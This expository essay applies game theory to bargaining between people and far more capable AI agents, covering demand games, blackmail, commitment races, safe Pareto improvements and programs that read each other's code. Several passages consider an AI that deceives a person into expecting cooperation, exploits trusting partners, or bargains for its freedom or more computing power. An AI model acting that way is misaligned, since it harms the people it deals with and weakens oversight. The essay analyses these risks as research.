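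A secret sequence does not help a player who wants to be obeyed, though. Mor and colleagues consider a machine with a profitable cycle, like the ten-state one, whose punishment ends only when the opponent plays a specific, randomly chosen sequence. An opponent that doesn't know the machine will almost certainly make a mistake in the cycle and trigger the punishment. It may then take exponentially long to get out, and meanwhile both sides lose the benefits of the cycle. Mor and colleagues also identify a class of simple machines that an opponent can learn quickly. These suit the weaker player better because she gains from her demand only once the other side has understood it.

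If the other side cannot read the weaker player's strategy directly, she can teach the other side what she will do by doing it repeatedly. Mor and colleagues give the example of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. One of them might keep going to her favourite event alone, getting nothing from those evenings, until the other learns that he can only have her company there.

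In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) asks how much larger one player's machine must be to exploit the other's limits in a repeated zero-sum game. Both players use finite automata, and each can choose a machine at random. The player with the smaller machine, which has *n* states, can toss a coin *n* times, store the results and play them repeatedly. In matching pennies there are 2*ⁿ* such sequences, and the larger machine can exploit the repetition only if it can identify which one it faces.

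Ben-Porath proves that if the larger machine's size is only a fixed power of the smaller one's, its advantage shrinks towards zero as both machines grow. This applies, for example, when the larger machine's size is the square of the smaller one's, as with a million states against a thousand or a hundred million against ten thousand. He also shows how a vastly larger machine can win by including a separate plan for every machine the other player might use. In a game with two moves, there are about 10²³ different ten-state machines, and beating them all this way could take about 10²⁴ states.

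These results limit what a player can achieve by watching the other side's moves. They do not apply when an agent can inspect a person's memory, because it could read the stored coin tosses. But if the agent can only watch, being much more capable may help it little in a competitive game and may make it easier to exploit in a mixed-motive game.

### The person who writes 9

Slepnev's demand game produces the same kind of advantage in a single round. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the person knows only that the agent predicts well, and reasons that writing 9 is safe because the agent will foresee it and write 1. The person is right, even though they could not have predicted what the agent would do in almost any other situation. Soares and Fallenstein compare the person's position to a "first mover advantage".

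Prediction in effect turns the demand game into an ultimatum game with the person as proposer. The person should ask for $9 rather than $10, because an agent that predicts a demand of $10 gets nothing whatever it writes, and so has no reason to write $0. If the players could write amounts in cents, the person could ask for $9.99.

Writing 9 also requires no sacrifice, because if the agent writes 1, any lower number would earn the person less. A responder in the ultimatum game who wants $9 has a harder task, because they must be someone who would turn down $8 once it was offered, even though refusing would cost them $8.

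Writing 9 is safer for the person when the agent is a better predictor. Suppose the agent believes that the person will write either 5 or 9, and that the probability of 9 is *p*. Writing 1 earns the agent $1 in both cases. Writing 5 earns it 5 × (1 − *p*) on average, so it writes 1 only if *p* is above 0.8. If the person writes 9 and the agent is only 70% sure of this, it will write 5 and both will get nothing. In matching pennies, by contrast, the second player loses more as the predictor's accuracy improves.

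Some forum writers find the outcome unsurprising because, in their view, the story stipulates that one player is a fixed demander, a party whose demand doesn't depend on how the other side will respond. They call such a party a rock, and a rock with a 9 painted on it would also receive $9. Others object that the person arrives at 9 by reasoning about the agent, and might write 5 if they thought the agent could not predict them or would not give way. Unlike a rock's demand, the person's choice therefore depends on what they believe about how the agent responds.

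### Threats against a predictable party

A predictable party can also lose by being willing to give in. In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail problem, a researcher predicts how an AI system will respond to a computer virus. Once the virus is running, the system can pay $100 million or lose at least $150 million. A system that follows causal decision theory pays, because the virus is already running and paying costs less. The researcher foresees the payment and therefore releases the virus.

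If the system's rule is to refuse to pay, the researcher foresees this and doesn't use the virus, so the system loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that under causal decision theory, it is best to build systems that refuse such demands, but also best to pay once a demand has arrived. They favour choosing a policy in advance and following it even after the demand arrives, which is the idea behind updateless decision theory.

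Firmness can be worthwhile even if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher cares only about average profit. Releasing the virus earns $100 million if the system pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so it is profitable only if the chance of payment is above 60%. Soares and Fallenstein's researcher is very risk-averse and would want a higher chance. Suppose also that the researcher misjudges firm and pliable systems with the same probability, *e*. A firm system faces the threat only when the researcher mistakes it for a pliable one, so it loses an average of 150 × *e* million dollars. A pliable system pays unless the researcher mistakes it for a firm one, for an average loss of 100 × (1 − *e*) million. The firm system loses less as long as *e* is below 0.4.

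The timing of a commitment can matter too. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher has a copy of the system's original program, but the system can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A system that follows causal decision theory will not rewrite itself to refuse to pay, because it reasons that the researcher is studying the old copy, which a change now cannot affect. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, because it expects to face the threat anyway and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

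Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that recommends becoming firm. The old copy would reason the same way as the system, so if the system decides to become firm, the researcher will find that the copy would too. People may face a similar choice if an agent has already built a detailed model of them. Deciding to be firm at that point can still help, provided the model is good enough to have predicted that decision.

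A willingness to give in can invite demands even when there is no threat behind them. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a system has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million because of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: when there is no scandal and the system would pay, and when there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains this rule. Evidential decision theory recommends paying because a system that pays can conclude that there is no scandal, even though the payment does nothing to prevent one.

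A system that would pay therefore receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and pays $100 million. In the other 0.4% of cases it receives no message and loses $150 million to the scandal, so its average loss is $100.2 million. A system that would refuse receives the message only when there is a scandal. It pays the researcher nothing, and its average loss is $0.6 million.

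### When the advantage holds

Predictability helps the person only if the agent predicts the person's number before choosing its own. If the agent had to write its number before learning anything about this person, it might write 5 because people often split evenly, and a person who wrote 9 would get nothing. The agent must also make its best response to the prediction. If its policy is to refuse to yield to such demands, a person who writes 9 gets nothing, even if the agent foresees the 9 perfectly.

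The person must also be truly unwilling to give way, because the agent responds to what the person will do, not to what they announce. In ultimatum experiments, people were willing to accept lower offers than they had said they would, and a predictor would base its offer on what they would actually accept. One way to become firmer is to follow a general rule rather than decide case by case. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013) studies the strategic advantages of rules of thumb that cover several different games when an opponent may observe them. For example, a shopkeeper who never bargains may lose an occasional sale but gives customers no reason to hold out for a discount.

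Modest demands require much less firmness than extreme ones. Suppose an agent is dividing $10 with a responder who always accepts the amount they demand, and the agent knows only how often the responder would refuse a $1 offer. If the responder demands $9, the agent can agree and keep $1 for certain, or offer $1 and keep $9 if the responder gives in. Agreeing is the better choice only if the responder would refuse the $1 offer more than eight times in nine. If the responder demands $5, the agent keeps $5 by agreeing, so refusing the $1 offer more than four times in nine is enough.

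Finally, the predictor must prefer giving way to having no deal. If the agent in the demand game could collect $2 elsewhere when the talks failed, it would have no reason to accept the $1 that a demand for $9 leaves it. In whole dollars, the person could demand at most $7 and still leave the agent better off with a deal. Even the firmest person can gain no more than the surplus from a deal, which is small when the agent could seize nearly everything by force.

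The same condition applies to threats. A firm system deters the researcher because releasing the virus would cost them $150 million if the system refused to pay. If the loss were only $1 million, releasing the virus would be profitable on average whenever the chance of payment was above about 1%, so the system would have to convince the researcher that it would almost certainly refuse.

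## Whether the stronger side can refuse to reward stubbornness

The person who writes 9 in Slepnev's demand game expects the agent to settle for the remaining dollar. Settling is the agent's best response, but it also gives everyone who understands the agent a reason to write 9. A capable agent might notice this and adopt a rule under which demanding $9 earns less than demanding $5.

### Whether the demand for 9 is fixed

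Some forum writers call the person a rock because they take the demand for 9 to be fixed. They think the agent has done nothing wrong, and they reject the comparison between the human who wins and the agent that loses. If opponents treat two kinds of player differently, the players face different problems, so their winnings don't show which reasons better.

Other forum writers answer that the person chooses 9 only because they expect the agent to simulate them and adapt, and that a person who expected the agent to write 5 regardless would write 5 too. The table shows what the agent receives in each case.

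| Agent's rule | Against a rock that demands 9 | Against a person who responds to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take whatever is left | $1 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | $0 | $5 |

An agent that refuses by always writing 5 loses $1 against a rock and gains $4 against a person who responds to that rule. If it can't tell them apart, the rule is better on average when more than one in five of those who would otherwise demand 9 respond to it.

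Forum writers call this the "stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligences would presumably agree to take $5 each, while a human who understands far less gets $9 when bargaining with one.

### Updateless policies

An agent that writes 5 after foreseeing a 9 gives up a dollar. This requires an updateless policy, a rule that the agent chose for its results across all situations and follows even after learning which situation it is in. For example, suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, you lose $100 by paying, but a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, compared with nothing for a policy of refusing.

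The agent in Soares and Fallenstein's version of the demand game already follows updateless decision theory but still gets $1. As formulated so far, the theory ignores what the agent observes, such as how a coin landed, but not what the agent can calculate. The agent calculates the person's number by running a simulation. It then treats "this person writes 9" as being as settled as 7 × 8 = 56, and looks for the best move given that fact. To hold out for $5, the agent would have to choose its rule as if it had not yet run the simulation, and keep to that rule afterwards.

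The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the participant has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot simulate the participant, but it can work out that the participant will simulate it, learn its prediction and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the participant gets $1,000 instead of $1 million. Someone suggested that the participant should decide not to simulate the predictor, but the reply was that existing formal versions of the theory have no concept of when to stop thinking.

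Nobody has a full theory that supplies one. The agent has to do some calculation before it can choose a policy, or it would not know what game it is playing or what people are like. But any calculation might turn up a fact that it would have done better to ignore. The agent also needs to assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't done yet. The forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a trade-off in whether to let future actions depend on future information. An agent that fixes its policy early may have to rely on poor guesses about people, while one that waits until it has simulated them is vulnerable to the demand for 9. A forum writer listed the stupid winner paradox as an open problem, and thirteen years later another judged that it was still open.

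### Partial refusal

An agent that always writes 5 gets nothing when it plays against a rock. A milder rule is to yield to an unfair demand some of the time, but not often enough to make the demand profitable. In Yudkowsky's novel *planecrash*, children learn this rule while dividing twelve sweets. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies it to threats and other games.

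Suppose the agent considers $5 each fair. If a person demands *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5, and the agent yields with probability *q*, the person gets *q* × *d* dollars on average. Demanding 5 would have earned them $5 for certain, so the larger demand is worse for them if

*q* < 5/*d*

The table applies this rule with *q* just below the limit.

| Person's demand | Chance that the agent yields | Person's average | Agent's average | Agent's payoff if it always yields |
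|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | $3 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | $2 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | $1 |

When the agent foresees that the person will ask for $9, it asks for $1 in 55% of cases and $5 in the rest. Both players get nothing when it asks for $5. The person therefore averages $4.95, slightly less than they would have got by asking for $5.

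The agent also pays for this policy. It averages 55 cents against someone who demands 9, where yielding would have earned it a dollar. It makes up the loss only if some people who would have demanded 9 ask for 5 instead. If *s* is the share of them who switch because of the policy, the agent's average is

5*s* + 0.55 × (1 − *s*)

This is more than $1 if *s* is above 0.45/4.45, or about 10%. Always refusing would earn the agent only 5*s*, so more than 20% of them would have to switch for it to earn more than $1.

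More people have to switch if their demands are modest, because the agent gains less from each switch. About 30% of people who would otherwise have demanded $7 have to switch, compared with about 40% of those who would have demanded $6.

A commenter on Samin's post suggested accepting an offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so the agent would accept $4 out of $10 with 40% probability. This also gives the other side a reason to offer half, but the agent rejects more offers than it would under Yudkowsky's rule, where it accepts $4 about 83% of the time.

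In games where failure is very costly, a small chance of refusal is enough. Samin considers a version of Chicken in which both drivers lose 100 if they crash and get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. He treats a coin toss to decide who swerves as fair, which gives each driver an average of 2. If the other driver commits to keep going, the agent swerves with a probability of 97%. The other driver then averages

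0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

which is less than the coin toss would have given them. The agent averages −3.97, far better than the −100 it would get by never swerving but worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving. The policy is worth that cost only if about half of the drivers who would have committed to keep going accept the coin toss instead.

These calculations show what such a policy would achieve, but they don't show that an ideal agent would adopt it. A commenter asked Samin whether anyone could derive the outcomes he recommends from a formal decision theory, and another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying this was an open problem.

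### When people miss the policy or disagree about fairness

Partial refusal changes what people demand only if they know about it before they choose. If they can't detect the policy, people won't change their demands, and the agent loses an average of 45 cents with each person who demands 9.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use such a policy in a workplace. Its author, who ran a risk analysis team, told a manager the probability of staying with the company after each possible performance rating: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a formal warning to improve. The rating was average, so the author rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6 and stayed. The manager did not see the roll. The author had offered a cryptographic way to prove that the result was random, but the company didn't think this was necessary. An agent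 dealing with strangers could not rely on that much trust.

One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who says they chose their offer before hearing about the responder's policy. Refusing can't change that offer, so the responder has to decide whether to give up money to influence other people, who may never hear about the refusal.

Those who do know the policy have little reason to respect it, since demanding $9 costs them only 5 cents on average. A person who thinks the agent yields 60% of the time, when it actually yields 55%, expects to average $5.40 and will demand $9. The same commenter argued that a fixed threshold of $5 gives an equally good incentive and is harder for optimists to misjudge. The agent can allow for such mistakes by yielding less often. If it yields to a $9 demand only 40% of the time, a person would have to overestimate that rate by more than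 15 percentage points to think the demand profitable. The agent would then need about 13% of people to switch.

Honest disagreement about what is fair creates a different problem. Suppose the person has done more of the work and believes $6 is a fair share, while the agent thinks $5 is fair. The agent refuses 17% of the time, which wastes $1.70 of the $10 on average. If the person sincerely thought $9 was fair, the average waste would be $4.50.

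The children in *planecrash* face this difficulty when some puzzles take more effort from one child than from the other. Over repeated play, they gradually agree on what is fair. Samin thinks that this is reasonable among children, but that an agent facing real aliens probably should not revise its idea of fairness, and certainly not towards a lopsided split. A commenter argued that in a complicated negotiation, two sides who never revise their ideas of fairness might lose almost as much as if they never gave in. The commenter added that if the agent revises its idea whenever people reject it, stubborn people can exploit it again.

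The rule also needs changing if the other side can make a second offer. Suppose a proposer first offers you $1 out of $10, and you accept with a probability of 55%. If you refuse, the proposer offers $5, which you accept. The proposer averages

0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = $7.20

so the unfair opening offer pays. Samin suggests refusing unfair offers until the other side reaches its final one, and using chance only then. A commenter replied that people sometimes have honest reasons for coming back with a better offer, such as discovering that their outside option is worse than they thought. You may be unable to tell this from a bargaining tactic, and if you refuse to reopen talks, you will miss some good deals.

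### Demands from people who do not respond to incentives

Samin recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player making a threat. A commenter objected that if a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve. If agents make an exception for things that cannot reason, then everyone has an incentive to look like a boulder. Samin answered that an agent should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody created, or turned themselves into, because they expected others to swerve.

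Companies sometimes use a similar tactic by having customer service staff who have no authority to change the terms. Arguing with these employees is pointless, but refusing the terms may still affect whether the company uses the tactic. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, argued more generally that refusing the demand of a "rock", an agent that cannot yield, punishes its earlier decision to become one. If most of the rocks an agent meets are former bargainers who made themselves unable to yield in order to win, the agent has reason to refuse them all.

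Some forum writers conclude that a superintelligence would ignore all threats, because an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them. In their example, people warn it that if it takes everything, they will run many copies of it and deprive those copies of reward in the few cases where they survive.

Stubbornness does not help these people much. If they would carry out the threat because they think it might work, the agent can remove that motive by being known to refuse. If they would punish the copies whatever the agent did, giving in would not prevent the harm. The hard case is someone who would do the harm if, and only if, the agent refused, but not in order to influence the agent. The forum writers admit that an agent might give in to such a person if it expected no imitators. But they think it will expect imitators, who would alter their own minds and hide the evidence to win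 the same concession. They call this a strong guess about the agents a superintelligence is likely to meet, and they have no proof of it.

An agent that predicts people very well could yield to those who are truly immovable and refuse those who are pretending. This would get it the most from the people it meets today, but it would also reward anyone who managed to become immovable. Its accuracy would therefore help only if few people could do so.

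Ignoring threats is different from ignoring every warning. Another commenter on Samin's post noted that a bank that says it will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage is describing what would be in its own interest anyway. Samin agreed that this is not a threat in the relevant sense. A seller who will walk away from $40 because another buyer has offered $50 isn't threatening anyone either, and a buyer who refuses to reward this firmness loses the lamp.

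### Commitment races

The stronger side can also gain from being firm. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten a party that is likely to give in, and will give in to a party that has already committed. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

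An agent moves "before" another here if it settles its demand without knowing the other's, regardless of which acts earlier in time, so both sides can move first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and by the time they find out, they have locked in demands that total 120% of it.

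Whether such a gamble looks worthwhile depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Suppose some counterparts wait and accept whatever is left, some have locked in a demand for 50%, and the rest have locked in 60%. Demanding 50% succeeds against the first two groups, while demanding 60% succeeds only against those who wait. If *w* is the share who wait and *f* is the share who have locked in 50%, the larger demand earns more on average if

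60*w* > 50*w* + 50*f*

Those who wait must outnumber those who have locked in a demand for 50% by more than five to one. A demand for 90% requires a ratio of only 1.25 to one, provided that those who wait would accept the remaining 10%. An agent that expects most others to wait will therefore make extreme demands, and two such agents will clash.

Good intentions don't prevent this. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to demands for more than Nash's solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

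Suppose two parties are dividing 100 sacks of grain. The first can use all of them, and the second can use only 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 sacks each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party about 67 sacks and the second about 33, so that each gets two thirds of what it could use. If each party has committed to the solution that favours it, they demand about 117 sacks between them, and each sees the other as the bully.

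Kokotajlo argues that even if intelligent agents foresee this, they may still make commitments before they are wise enough to make good ones. Both would gain if both thought longer, but each gains individually by committing while it knows less. He calls his claims strong but weakly held and isn't certain the problem is a big one, though in a note from September 2020 he called it one of the most important things to think about.

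People are poorly equipped for such a race. Kokotajlo points out that an AI system could commit itself by altering its own code, while people can rarely make themselves keep a lifelong commitment. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she could not bind herself to do it. If a person really cannot back down from a demand for $9, and the agent adopted a policy of refusing such demands before learning about this person, both may end up with nothing.

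### Whether capable agents can avoid the race

Some forum writers think that capable agents can avoid such races by making fair demands and refusing unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, writing under Samin's post, objected that both sides of a threat face the same choice. The target does well to ignore the threat if the threatener will adapt to that policy, but the threatener likewise does well to stick to the threat if the target will adapt. Being firm therefore works for the target only if the threatener does not do the same. The target may have some advantages, such as cooperation with other targets, but the commenter thought that other considerations favoured the threatener.

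Others expect highly intelligent agents to settle on the same way of bargaining, just as they would agree on the answers in arithmetic. Critics reply that the best way to bargain depends on whom you expect to meet. Two agents may both reason correctly from experience and still bargain differently, because one has mostly met counterparts who gave in and the other has mostly met counterparts who refused. Agents may also have to bargain over something important before they are intelligent enough to agree on a method.

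Updateless policies solve part of the problem. An updateless agent can correct a poor commitment if it made that commitment only because it had overlooked a fairer division. But it still has to ignore the other side's demand, because taking that demand into account would weaken its position. If both agents do this, they are playing a game of Chicken in which neither responds to the other's move.

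Conditional commitments have a similar problem. An AI system could demand 60% unless it finds that the other side has locked in an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an opponent who knows about this exception can exploit it by demanding more, which gives the system a reason to drop the exception.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that agents have no need to hurry. Each could avoid simulating the other until it had thought carefully and settled its own demand. To keep small clashes from turning into disasters, each side would also commit to a limited punishment. In the post's example, two sides each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with *x* percent,

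*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*)

so *x* is 47. The clash costs them 6% of the pie between them. If both demanded 60%, each would allow the other only 40%, because that is all its own demand leaves over. Each side would then end up with 20%, so the method works well only if the demands nearly fit together.

The post may have a fatal flaw, which its author noticed within days. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to rocks that became rocks before they knew about the exception. Every agent has a reason to add it, because yielding to those rocks would earn the agent something and the exception couldn't have tempted them to become rocks. But then an agent that becomes a rock without knowing about the exception still wins, and the race may begin again.

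The critics think that fair demands will be more common than extreme ones, since more counterparts will accept them, and that intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But they dispute the claim that intelligence guarantees this.

### Safe Pareto improvements

If two sides can't agree on what is fair, they may still be able to make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Formally, the change replaces each combination of strategies *p* that they might have used with a new combination *f*(*p*), and no party does worse under *f*(*p*) than under *p*.

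The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% of the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. They could agree that, if the talks fail, both will try to seize control without using the device. Alternatively, they could simulate a war and honour the result. Either way, neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness.

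Another method is to adopt what researchers call a surrogate goal. Suppose a farmer fears that someone will threaten to burn down his barn. He makes himself care slightly more about a worthless scarecrow than about the barn. An extortionist then does better to threaten the scarecrow, because the farmer would pay slightly more readily to save it. The farmer pays about as often as before, but if he refuses and the extortionist burns the scarecrow, the farmer still has his barn.

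Making failure less painful can encourage people to demand more. In the demand game, suppose the agent yields to a 9 with a probability of 55%, so that the person averages $4.95. The two then agree that each will receive $2 whenever their demands clash. This helps both of them if their demands stay the same. But a person who demands 9 now averages

0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 2 = $5.85

which is more than the $5 they would get by asking for half. People who would have asked for $5 now have a reason to demand 9. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for arrangements in which each side makes the same demand as it would have made if the other had refused to take part.

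In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to join such an arrangement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The proposed way to avoid bad incentives is to make a fallback offer that is no better for the other side than giving in to you would have been.

Suppose the person demands $9 and the agent always demands $5. The person would get $5 by giving in, and the agent would get $1 by doing so. The fallback pays them these amounts and throws away the remaining $4. The agent gets the same dollar it would have gotten by yielding, while the person gains nothing by demanding $9 instead of $5. Against a rock, this is better for the agent than partial refusal, which would earn it 55 cents. However, the agent might prefer to leave the person slightly less than $5, because someone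 who gets $5 either way has no reason not to demand $9.

The result assumes that the agents commit independently, that they hold certain beliefs about counterparts who opt out, and that each can verify exactly what the other would have done in different circumstances. Two programs that can read each other's code might meet the last condition, but a person would find it very hard to verify this about a far more capable agent. The parties might also insist on different improvements and would then have to bargain over which one to use.

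Early decisions could rule out these arrangements altogether. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This precaution is sensible, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but it is not confident enough to rely on this. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without first considering safe Pareto improvements.

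## Why it matters that only one side can read the other

The fifth premise is that a person cannot foresee what a far more capable agent will do. In Slepnev's demand game, the person hardly needs to foresee this, because it is enough to know that the agent will make its best response. Foresight matters much more when one side has to give something up first and rely on the other to give something in return later.

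### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a problem of this kind in the 1980s, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds figures to it. A traveller is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for him as losing $1 million. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

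Once he is safe in the city, he gains nothing by paying, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping the money. A traveller who follows either theory and knows this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave him behind. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory instead, which is closely related to updateless decision theory. A traveller who follows it considers what would happen if his way of deciding led to a different choice. If it led him to keep the money, an accurate driver would have foreseen this and left without him, so the theory recommends paying.

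Suppose the driver picks up everyone she expects to pay and judges both kinds of traveller with 99% accuracy. A traveller who would pay loses $10,990 on average, including the small risk of being left to die, while one who would keep the money loses $990,000. The traveller who would pay does better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

A traveller who really would pay therefore gains from being easy to read. Because the driver does her part first, she needs to read him, but he doesn't need to read her. Suppose the trip costs her $200 in time and fuel. If she can't tell who will pay, the trip is worth making only if more than one traveller in five pays. If she believes half of them will pay, she might pick up everyone. Each traveller then gets the lift whether or not he would pay, and only conscience or gratitude gives him a reason to pay.

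A person who bargains with a far more capable agent could easily be in the driver's position. The agent might ask for its freedom or more computing power now and promise something valuable later.

### Programs that read each other

If both sides can read each other, they can sometimes cooperate without enforcement. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed this for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's text before choosing. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

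If both players submit this program, each copy compares the texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so both players get 2. If one player submits a program that always defects, the texts differ and the other program defects too, so the player who switched gets 1 instead of 2. Neither player can gain by submitting something else, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. Without programs that read each other, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect.

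Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the demand game, these outcomes still include every way of dividing the $10. Reading each other lets the two sides rely on an agreement, but it doesn't determine who gets the larger share.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line, the texts differ and both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, whose choice depends on what the other program does instead of how its code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

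Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each has to prove something about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

1. Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a proof of *S* exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself.
3. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. This follows from the programs' code, so the logical system in which the FairBots search for proofs can prove it.
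4. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.
5. A proof of *S* therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Slepnev, who also came up with the demand game, proved this first. FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages. As long as the logical system proves no falsehoods, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

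Real programs can't search forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considered FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is very low, they find no proof and both defect, but if it is high enough, they cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how high the limit has to be as an open problem.

A program can also use simulation instead of proof, as in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018). With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. After 20 levels on average, one of them cooperates without looking, and every level above copies that choice.

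People have much less access to one another. Levine notes that they judge each other's intentions from tone of voice, body language and facial expressions, and use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible.

### When only one side can read

Now suppose a person plays the same game against an agent that can foresee how the person will respond. The agent chooses its best response to the person's rule.

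| Person's rule | Agent's best response | Person gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate only if the agent will cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |

The last rule is best for the person, but they can follow it only if they can tell what the agent will do. Their judgment doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability *a*, an agent that cooperates gets 2 when the person recognises this and 0 when they don't, for an average of 2*a*. An agent that defects gets 1 when the person recognises this and 3 when they don't, for an average of 3 − 2*a*. The agent does better by cooperating only if *a* is above 75%, so it will defect if the person can only guess.

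A person who can't read the agent does best to defect, which leaves both sides with 1. The agent would therefore gain by making its intentions clear. But it would gain even more, getting 3, by misleading the person into thinking it will cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. An agent that worked this way could be a reliable partner to other AI systems and still exploit a person who trusted it blindly.

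The essay *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares such an agent to a used-car dealer who can tell which customers understand cars. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer asks for $8,000. If he picked a car at random, buying it would make sense as long as more than 80% of his cars worked. But he sells the working cars to mechanics and shows you a broken one, because he can tell that you won't notice. Knowing what share of his cars work therefore doesn't help you.

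### Partial readability

Most people are only partly transparent. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls players translucent if a change in one player's plans might become visible to the other. In the paper's example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, *r*, and being sued brings a large penalty, *p*. Each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, and the plan leaks with probability ε. If a firm learns that the other is going to sue, it sues too.

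If both firms cooperate, as each expects, each gets 0. A firm that decides to sue instead gains *r*, but there is a chance ε that its decision leaks and the other firm sues it too, which costs it *p*. Suing therefore earns *r* − *p*ε on average, and cooperating is better if *p*ε is greater than *r*. For example, if suing earns $1 million and being sued costs $20 million, suing is no better than cooperating once the chance of a leak reaches 5%. Halpern and Pass suggest that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

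The same formula can describe an unequal pair. Suppose an agent always discovers a person's plans, while the person has only a 1% chance of discovering the agent's. With the same rewards and penalties, the person loses $19 million by planning to sue, while the agent gains an average of $800,000 by doing the same, so the risk of discovery deters only the person. At a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the reward to deter the agent.

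A person may also be able to pay to examine the agent more closely. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that Alice is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. If the company is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If the company cheats, the assistant takes the savings and the profit, a total of $150,000. Alice expects the company to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

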